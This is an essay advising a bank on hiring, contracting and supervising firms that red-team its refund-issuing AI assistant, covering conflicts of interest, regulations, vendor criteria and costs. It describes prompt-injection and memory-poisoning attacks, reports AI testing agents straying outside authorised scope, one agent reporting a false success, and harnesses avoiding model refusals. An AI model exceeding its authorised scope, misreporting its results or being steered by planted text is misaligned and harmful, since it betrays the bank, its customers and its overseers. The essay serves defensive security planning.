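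Suppose the bank uses Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, to choose between an OpenAI model and a competitor's. Promptfoo's staff decide which attacks to include in the test. Even if nobody rigs it, OpenAI's engineers could train their models against those attacks before the competitor sees them. The OpenAI model would then do better on the test than against an attack that neither company had seen. Neither announcement describes a barrier between the people who write the tests and the people who build the models. Webster and D'Angelo plan closer integration because they expect it to help teams catch weaknesses earlier. That would benefit customers who have already chosen OpenAI, but the integration is a problem for those still comparing models.

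Because the code is open, the bank can read the tests, track how they change and keep an old copy, but the code won't show which attacks were left out. Before deciding what to buy, the bank should repeat the comparison with another maker's tool or with attacks its own staff have written.

Companies that sell defences have also bought AI testing specialists. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and F5 bought CalypsoAI. A tester with such an owner gains from reporting flaws that the owner's product can fix. This encourages it to write harsher reports and to recommend a filter when the bank would do better to remove the assistant's access to refunds. A long-term partner can also be sold during the relationship, so the contract should require the firm to announce a sale and let the bank leave if one happens. Brundage and colleagues want auditors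 of AI developers to disclose all their financial relationships, and the same disclosure would be a very small burden on a testing firm.

### What the rules require

Several sets of rules define who may do this kind of work, some for tests and others for audits.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks and other financial companies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details of DORA's most demanding tests, threat-led penetration tests, in which testers attack an institution's live systems while imitating attackers who are likely to target it. The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, covers systems that handle card data. The EU's AI Act, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) deal with the developers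 of the most capable general-purpose models, so they concern the company that rents a bank its model more than the bank itself.

| Rule | What must happen | Who may do it | When an outsider is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, ordinary tests | Tests of critical systems at least once a year | Independent testers, internal or external | Never |
| DORA, threat-led tests | An attack on live systems, normally at least every three years, at selected institutions | External testers, or internal ones with the authority's approval | At least every third test; every test at the largest banks |
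| PCI DSS 4.0.1, penetration tests | A test every year and after significant changes | A qualified internal or external tester with "organizational independence" | Never |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, external scans | A scan every three months | A scanning company that the card council has approved | Always |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | The developer or outsiders | Never |
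| EU code of practice, same models | Model evaluation | The developer, plus qualified independent evaluators | Usually, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for failed searches |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Always |

The card standard requires an outsider to run the largely automatic scan, but it allows employees to do the penetration test, which depends much more on skill and candour. The tester must have "organizational independence", which means independence from the people who manage the system. The card council's 2017 guidance is slightly stricter and would exclude a firm that helped install, maintain or support the system it is testing. A firm that only advised on the design could probably still argue that it qualifies.

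DORA has stricter conditions for threat-led tests. External testers must provide at least five references from earlier assignments. Their team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each, and the firm must carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. A mixed team of employees and outsiders counts as internal, so a bank can't satisfy the requirement for an external test by adding one consultant to its own staff. Even an internal team must get its information about likely attackers from an outside company. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, DORA allows internal testers so that companies can use resources they already have.

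Yet "external" in DORA still means a firm that the bank selects and pays. The conditions for external testers don't limit how often a bank may hire the same one. The conflict rules in the European Commission's regulation deal mainly with work done at the same time, such as helping to defend the bank while supplying intelligence for the attack. A design review nine months earlier would probably fall outside them. A public authority provides stronger protection by taking part in every phase of the test, including the choice of testers. At the end it confirms that the bank carried out the test properly, but this doesn't mean that the bank's defences held.

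SB 315 requires an audit, but the auditor does not have to attack any systems. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out in *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors check companies against the companies' own published safety frameworks. If a developer promised two rounds of red teaming and did them badly, an auditor might still find that it had substantially complied. California and New York have similar laws for AI developers, but those laws do not require an audit.

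The Illinois General Assembly took the risk that payment could bias an auditor more seriously than the other rule-makers did. Under its Act, a developer may pay its auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would surely count, but a large consulting contract might not.

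SB 315 looks weak compared with the Gujarat reform. The developer still chooses the auditor and pays it directly, nobody repeats a random part of the work, and auditors earn no bonus for accuracy. The Act doesn't limit how many years an auditor may stay, whereas Gujarat's unreformed system allowed at most three in a row. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to have both the technical knowledge and the required independence at first (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). With few auditors and few, very large clients, each client's future business would be worth a great deal to its auditor.

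### Rotation, separation, second reviewers and publication

Clients can change firms every few years to keep the relationship from becoming too comfortable. This had little success in Gujarat, where auditors wrongly passed more than a quarter of readings despite the three-year limit. Each plant still chose its next auditor, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency. After Enron, American legislators considered requiring companies to rotate auditors but decided against it. The EU has since required listed companies and banks to change auditors, generally after ten years.

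The better reason to rotate penetration testers is that a new firm finds different flaws, as Meta's two auditors did. But a new firm needs time to learn the system. A fixed term also leaves a firm with less future business to protect in its last report, because it knows it cannot renew. The bank could tell one firm at the start that its term is three years, then use another firm in the fourth.

The bank can address self-review by hiring one firm to advise on the design and another to run the launch test, giving the second firm the threat model so that it doesn't start from scratch. Using separate teams inside one firm is cheaper. For threat-led tests, the EU rules let the same company supply both the intelligence and the testers as long as the staff work separately. This can stop people from testing their own advice, but both teams still depend on the same client. If the bank hires two firms,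 the second may exaggerate the flaws in its competitor's design to win the whole account.

Having a second reviewer check the firm's work comes closest to the backchecks in Gujarat. Suppose the firm's report lists 50 attacks as failed, but the testers skipped five of them. A reviewer who requests the logs of ten attacks, chosen at random, has a 69% chance of requesting at least one log that doesn't exist. This check takes perhaps a day. Repeating the ten attacks would take longer and give weaker evidence, because a different result might only reflect the model's variability.

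Reviewing logs can't reveal attacks that the firm never listed. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman for catching such omissions, in which whoever commissions the check secretly changes something and sees whether the checker reports it. The bank could add a seemingly forgotten account with refund rights to the test environment. If the report doesn't mention the account, the testers either missed it or kept quiet, and the bank would want to know either way.

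Who should run these checks depends on who might be deceived. If the bank worries that its testers are lazy, it can choose the reviewer and plant the flaw itself. If customers worry that the bank and the firm both want a clean report, a large customer or the regulator would have to choose the reviewer, because the bank could ask its own choice of reviewer for leniency too. Brundage and colleagues' proposals for AI developers include a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the companies and the firms that check them.

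Publication raises the chance that somebody notices an omission. Anyone could compare the two WhatsApp reports and see what each firm had missed. But publication also gives the client a stronger reason to want a flattering report, and a client who can decide after the test whether to publish will tend to publish the good reports. The bank can avoid this selective publication by committing before the test to publish a summary whatever the result, once it has had time to fix the flaws. SB 315 sets a publication deadline of 30 days after the developer receives the audit report, but the developer may redact the report, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, according to DLA Piper (2026).

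The most effective change would be to stop clients from choosing and paying their own testers, as the Gujarat reform did. None of the rules above goes that far. DORA has a partly similar arrangement, in which a supplier that serves several financial companies can hire an external tester for all of them together, and one of those companies directs the work. A group of banks that rent the same model could ask its developer for such a test, which would at least separate the company that pays the tester from the one that directs it.

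The bank can't arrange this alone before October, but it can ask for a different letter. "The assistant is safe to use" is a judgement, and customers can rely on it only if they trust the firm's independence. The firm could instead write that it tested a named version between two dates, reported four serious findings, confirmed three fixes and found one flaw still open. A long-term partner can make those statements credibly because a second firm could check each one against the records. If customers insist on a judgement as well, the bank should get it from a firm that didn't advise on the design and has no promise of further work.

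## Choosing, pricing and supervising a partner

An independent firm is of little use to the bank if it can't attack an AI system well. Buyers find this skill hard to judge because good and bad firms may describe their services in the same words. In February 2026, OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a guide to choosing testing firms and automated tools.

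### Questions for a testing firm

OWASP's signs of a strong firm include repeatable attacks that run over several messages, custom tests that turn up new findings, and human review of the serious ones, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. A strong firm can also test systems that remember things between sessions, and it explains how a technical failure would affect the business. The warning signs are stock jailbreaks passed off as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, scores that nobody can explain, and tests that check only the model's text, not what its tools do.

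The table adapts these criteria into questions that the bank could ask about its assistant.

| Question | An answer that should satisfy | An answer that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Can you show us an attack that took several messages, and run it again? | A full log with the model version, and the number of successes in repeated runs | One screenshot |
| What have you found recently that was on no public list? | An anonymised flaw that depended on how one client's business worked | The size of the firm's jailbreak library |
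| Who checks a serious finding? | A named tester who reproduces it before it goes into the report | "Our platform validates findings automatically" |
| How would you test the refund tool and the assistant's memory? | Direct requests to the refund service, text planted in one session and checked in the next, and a look at the tool logs | A list of forbidden things they will ask the chatbot to say |
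| How do you calculate your risk score? | The formula and the raw counts | A single number and a coloured dial |
| What will you leave out? | A list, with reasons | "Nothing" |
| Where will our data go? | Storage places, deletion dates and every AI supplier that receives any of it | A link to a privacy policy |

The question about scores is worth pressing because an assistant can score well despite a serious weakness. Suppose a tool sends 1,000 attacks, of which 980 ask for harmless content such as limericks and 20 ask for forbidden refunds. If all the refund attacks succeed and the rest fail, the tool can accurately give the assistant 98 out of 100.

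OWASP also wants logs that let a client replay an attack exactly. Model outputs vary, so a firm can't promise that a replay will succeed, but it can promise to send the same messages in the same order to the same model version and count how often the attack succeeds.

The demands on a firm depend on the type of system it tests. OWASP's simple category covers customer chatbots, helpers for staff and assistants that answer from company documents. For these, a firm should be able to hold long hostile conversations, adopt false personas, and manipulate which documents the assistant retrieves and how it interprets them. The firm should report how often jailbreaks succeed, attacks get past the filters and the assistant invents facts, and how serious any leaks are.

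Agents and groups of agents that pass work to each other fall into the advanced category. For these systems, the firm must also test whether an attacker can alter the requests that go to tools, plant instructions in memory, spread a manipulation from one agent to the next, or get an ordinary user's agent to run an administrator's tool. The useful measurements are how often the agent makes an unsafe tool call and how often it calls a tool by mistake. A firm with a good record of testing chatbots may never have run these tests.

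The German testing firm usd criticises the two categories in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) because a supposedly simple chatbot can handle sensitive data, connect to internal systems and trigger actions. Its consultants also think that OWASP gives too much prominence to automated tools and too little to the websites, apps and servers around the model. usd sells tests by human experts, so the second criticism suits its business, but the first is right. The bank's assistant looks like a chatbot but can pay out money, so the bank should hold firms to the advanced standard.

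Because OWASP's guide is public, any salesperson can learn the right answers from it. A short paid trial is harder to fake. The bank could give two shortlisted firms a day each with a copy of the assistant in which its own staff have planted three flaws, such as a refund limit that fails for foreign currencies. Three flaws are too few to rank two good firms, but if one firm finds none of them and submits 40 jailbreaks, the bank has found a weakness that it would not have found with a questionnaire.

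Accreditation can help with the shortlist, although CREST now has two AI accreditations that are easy to confuse. On 28 July 2026, CREST began to assess how testing firms use AI in their own work (CREST, 2026). Security Arsenal, a security company, argues that buyers previously had no credible way to tell whether a firm used AI carefully or recklessly. The first ten firms had passed by early September, according to Poireault's (2026) *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. A later standard covers whether a firm can test its clients' AI systems, including their document search, memory, tools and anything downstream that their output affects, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. For its assistant, the bank mainly needs a firm with the later accreditation.

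### How testers use AI, and what the contract should say about it

Most firms the bank might hire will use AI in the work. In November 2026 CREST published a survey of 26 firms that carry out threat-led penetration tests like those DORA requires. These tests mostly target ordinary systems rather than AI ones. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* that 81% of the firms use AI beyond experimentation, most often to write reports and assess results, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. About two thirds expect AI to support at least 40% of their tasks within a year. CREST's earlier research on ordinary penetration tests, *AI in Penetration Testing*, found that 47% of organisations used AI for reporting and 44% for vulnerability scanning.

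Few of these firms let AI attack on its own. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question allows it, but one commercial provider does. The sample is small, so even if a fifth of all regulated providers allowed it, there would be about a 9% chance that none of 11 chosen at random did.

A survey of individual testers suggests looser habits. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) questioned 167 people with penetration-testing experience, 159 of whom had used language models for it in the past year. Sixty of those 159 usually gave the model a goal, a scope and some constraints, then supervised it as it chose and carried out the steps. Of all 159 users, 13% said they never needed to intervene. The respondents came from public security communities and more than a third did not work in security, so they may not resemble the staff of a regulated firm. Even so, the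 bank should ask what the testers on its job will do, as well as what the firm's policy allows.

In CREST's survey, 92% of respondents think a firm needs the client's explicit approval before it sends client information to an outside AI service, and 62% identified autonomous testing as needing such approval. 商傳媒's *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the survey, adds that 85% expect future contracts to include AI terms and 81% expect clients to ask them within a year how they use AI.

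The bank can therefore ask for the following without seeming difficult:

- The firm names every outside AI service it will use, where that service stores data, how long it keeps it, who can see it and whether anyone trains models on it. No customer data goes there without the bank's written approval.
- A person approves any action that could change live data, move money or lock an account.
- The network limits and stop conditions for agent tests also cover the firm's own AI tools.
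- The firm's logs show which actions the AI took, which ones a tester took and who approved what. The bank gets a copy.
- A finding that AI produced goes into the report only after a tester has reproduced it.

TrustedSec, an American testing firm, announced similar terms in October 2026 for the OpenAI models it plans to use. It will use them only with the client's authorisation, set rules for data handling and human review for each engagement, and validate the models' findings itself.

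Requiring human approval during an attack makes some tests less realistic. If a bank is testing how quickly its staff notice an intruder, an attack that pauses for a signature every few minutes is slower than a real one. CREST recommends recording such changes and considering how they affect the conclusions, which seems better than dropping the approvals.

Contract terms about scope matter more when testers use AI. In a controlled experiment, Yu and colleagues matched 40 testers in pairs by experience and gave one of each pair a language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network, with the same written limits. Supervision by a professional was not enough to keep the model within those limits. Testers with the model made 505 attempts on targets outside the authorised scope, and those without it made eight. Four people made 87% of the 505 attempts, but 15 of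 the 20 testers with the model went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it.

### Automated tests compared with human professionals

The same experiment shows why firms accept that risk. Testers with the model averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without it. Of the 20 testers with the model, 13 got into the internal network, compared with three of those without it. The bank could conclude that it no longer needs specialists, because its own staff can use the same tools.

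Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. One of the agents, ARTEMIS, was the researchers' own. It divides the job among many copies of a language model that work in parallel, and a separate component checks their findings. The researchers scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and severity, counting about ten hours of work from each professional and from ARTEMIS.

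The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second, behind one professional and ahead of nine. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. The other version came seventh out of 15, with six valid findings out of 11. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings. ARTEMIS once reported that a default password had worked because the server replied "200 OK", when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found, because reaching it meant using a graphical interface. But it got into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers refused to load the page.

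The paper's summary compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional. Neither version's price includes supervision, although a researcher watched every run and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. The $60 is an employee's hourly pay, which is much less than a firm charges.

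The models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones are far stronger. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute had built to test AI hackers, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. Running costs can also be very low. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), an automated system found 31 confirmed flaws in a practice network for $112.40, or $3.63 each. By the paper's rough estimate, similar coverage from a junior tester at $150 an hour would have cost $1,200 to $2,400. The practice network is deliberately vulnerable, so a bank shouldn't expect to find flaws in its own network at that price.

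The vulnerabilities that automated testing misses are a bigger problem than its cost. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) compared several testing agents and found that every configuration missed many vulnerabilities. Repeated runs can widen coverage, but with some agents they mainly add false findings. Yu and colleagues also let their model work alone, and it produced 22 findings, more than the average tester with or without AI, but never got into the internal network. The testers who worked without AI found 16 flaws that nobody in the AI-assisted group did, including ten rated high and one rated critical. One of these testers also got the highest score in the experiment.

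That study used a fairly light model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and a stronger one might have got further on its own. A more lasting limitation for the bank is that all the targets were conventional networks. The results are good evidence that automation could help test the bank's servers and refund service, but they show almost nothing about whether it would find a complaint email that gets the assistant to issue a refund.

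Some buyers have become more cautious about full automation. In surveys from Cobalt, the share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for security testing fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and 78% said that fully automated tools had missed critical flaws (Muncaster, 2026, *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*). Cobalt sells penetration tests, so it benefits from that conclusion.

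### Cyber models for vetted firms

Cheaper automation makes it easier for the bank to test its own systems, but restrictions on the models may push it back towards hiring an outside firm. Ordinary versions of the leading models often refuse to help with attacks because their developers can't easily tell a tester from a criminal. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates.

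OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved users two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specially to find and exploit flaws (OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*). In OpenAI's testing, the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work. Approved partners may also use the models on behalf of their customers (OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*). These partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks.

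A hired firm may therefore bring a tool that the bank's own tester doesn't have. The value of this depends on whether the bank could get the same help elsewhere, which it might do in at least three ways.

A bank could apply to Daybreak itself, since OpenAI recommends the Blue level as the starting point for most defenders. It could also use a less restrictive model. Yu and colleagues chose theirs partly because it did authorised testing work without frequent refusals. Refusals can also depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code, a programming tool, refused the university task outright, while ARTEMIS got no refusals from the same model. Developers may have closed that gap since 2025, and a bank would be unwise to base a testing programme on getting around its supplier's safeguards.

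The restricted models also help most with conventional attacks, such as bypassing a login or chaining several software flaws. A tester who attacks the assistant through a complaint email needs persuasive text and a good understanding of the refund process, and ordinary models will often help with both. I would treat Daybreak access as a modest advantage when comparing firms, much less important than a good answer to the question about tools and memory. The bank should also ask whether a firm that depends on OpenAI for its tools is the right one to test an OpenAI model.

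### An illustrative annual budget

Testing firms generally quote for each job, so the bank can't look up the price of an AI penetration test. The illustrative budget below is based on the few published figures. Lin and colleagues give the average American penetration tester's salary as $125,034, the cost of the better ARTEMIS run as $944 and the usual length of a test as one to two weeks. For outside testers, the budget uses the junior rate mentioned above, $150 an hour or $1,200 a day.

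The remaining figures are assumptions. Benefits, equipment and training add 30% to the salary, and an employee works 230 days a year, so a day of an employee's time costs about $707. An outside test takes two people two weeks, and a retest takes two days. If the bank has no tester of its own, somebody else on its staff spends 30 days a year preparing the tests, answering questions and following up on the fixes. The mix uses half of an employee's time, and the other half goes to unrelated security work.

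| Yearly cost for one assistant | In-house tester | Periodic engagements | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who tests | $162,500 | None | $81,300 |
| Staff time to manage the firm | Included above | $21,200 | Included above |
| Outside tests | None | $48,000 (two) | $24,000 (one) |
| Outside retests | None | $9,600 (four) | $2,400 (one) |
| Monthly automated runs | $11,300 | None | $11,300 |
| **Total** | **$173,800** | **$78,800** | **$119,000** |

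Periodic engagements cost the least, but they provide only 48 days of testing and leave the assistant untested for most of the year. For about $40,000 more, the mix adds a monthly automated run and someone who knows the system and can test a new tool the week the programmers add it.

The outside rate is the least reliable figure in the table, because a specialist in AI systems will surely charge more than a junior tester of ordinary networks. If the other figures stay the same, periodic engagements are cheapest up to about $340 an hour, the mix is cheapest from there to about $460, and the in-house tester is cheapest above that. The salary may also be too low. 商傳媒 reports that 88% of the firms in CREST's survey expect to need more testers with AI skills, so the bank would have to compete with them for staff.

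The number of systems can matter more than either price. For three similar assistants, periodic engagements would cost about $236,000 a year, while one employee who could cover all three would cost about $196,000, including the automated runs.

The automated runs look cheap partly because their main cost, the tester's time, is in another row. If the tester watches a 16-hour run from start to finish, as the researchers did with ARTEMIS, the bank pays $944 for the model and about $1,400 for the tester's time. Twelve such runs take the tester 24 working days. ARTEMIS was searching a university network, so $944 is only a placeholder for the cost of attacking a banking assistant.

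None of the totals includes the time programmers spend fixing what the testers find. Adversa AI's *Red teaming agentic AI* similarly argues that buyers learn little from consulting fees and subscription prices unless they also count the internal work each option requires. Adversa, which sells continuous automated testing, concedes that findings from such a platform accumulate unless the buyer has a process for acting on them.

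### Inventory, fixes and the launch decision

In Cobalt's data from its own engagements, clients had fixed 38% of the flaws in systems built on language models at the time of the analysis, the lowest share for any type of system. The average time to fix these flaws rose from 19 to 36 days in a year. Nearly a third of the findings from AI tests were rated high risk, 2.7 times the average for conventional software.

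Cobalt sells testing, and these figures make AI systems look like a good reason to buy more of it. The 38% is also a snapshot, so it includes flaws that testers reported shortly before the count and clients may have fixed since. If the average time to fix covers only fixed flaws, as is usual, it understates how long flaws stay open. Meta fixed a larger share of the flaws in the two WhatsApp audits, but it has more engineers than most of Cobalt's clients and knew that the reports would be public.

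Some AI findings also stay open because the bank can't retrain a rented model and has to decide between an imperfect filter and a costly redesign. The testing firm can explain the options, but the bank has to choose. Several other jobs also stay with the bank, however much it spends on outside firms.

An organisation first needs to know what AI it has. On its page *AI Red Teaming*, OWASP advises organisations to identify every AI system in operation and rate its risk by how independently it acts, how sensitive its data are and how much harm it could do. A security firm tests only the systems its client tells it about, so if the marketing department has connected a chatbot to the customer database without telling anyone, the chatbot will go untested. Adversa believes that most organisations run more agents than their security chiefs know about, though it gives no figures. An organisation can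 easily check by comparing its inventory with its bills from AI providers.

Every fix also needs an owner, a named person with the authority to make it. At the bank, the payments team owns the refund limit, and the programmers who wrote the assistant's instructions own those. A flaw in the rented model needs an owner too, although nobody at the bank can repair it. That person has to report the flaw to the provider, keep following up, and decide what the assistant should stop doing in the meantime.

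The firm can repeat its attacks, but the bank has to notice changes to the system and order the retest, because the firm won't know when a programmer has added a tool. It helps if the contract gives the bank the attack scripts as well as the written findings, so that its own staff can rerun the attacks the same day. An owner shouldn't be able to close a finding without a retest.

The bank should decide whether to launch. A testing firm can explain how an attacker would get a refund and how often the attack worked, but it doesn't know what a month's delay would cost the bank, how much fraud the bank can absorb or what the bank has promised its regulator. Before the test, the bank should write down which findings would stop the launch, because afterwards everyone will be under pressure to judge the unresolved ones minor. For any finding the bank decides to live with, a senior manager should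 sign to accept the risk until a set date.

Suppose the firm reports ten flaws in September and the bank fixes them at about the same rate as Cobalt's clients. In October, four are fixed and six are still open, including the one that lets a complaint email trigger a refund. The bank can still launch the assistant to answer questions and look up accounts, while staff continue to handle refunds. It can let the assistant issue refunds once the firm has retried the email and failed to get one.
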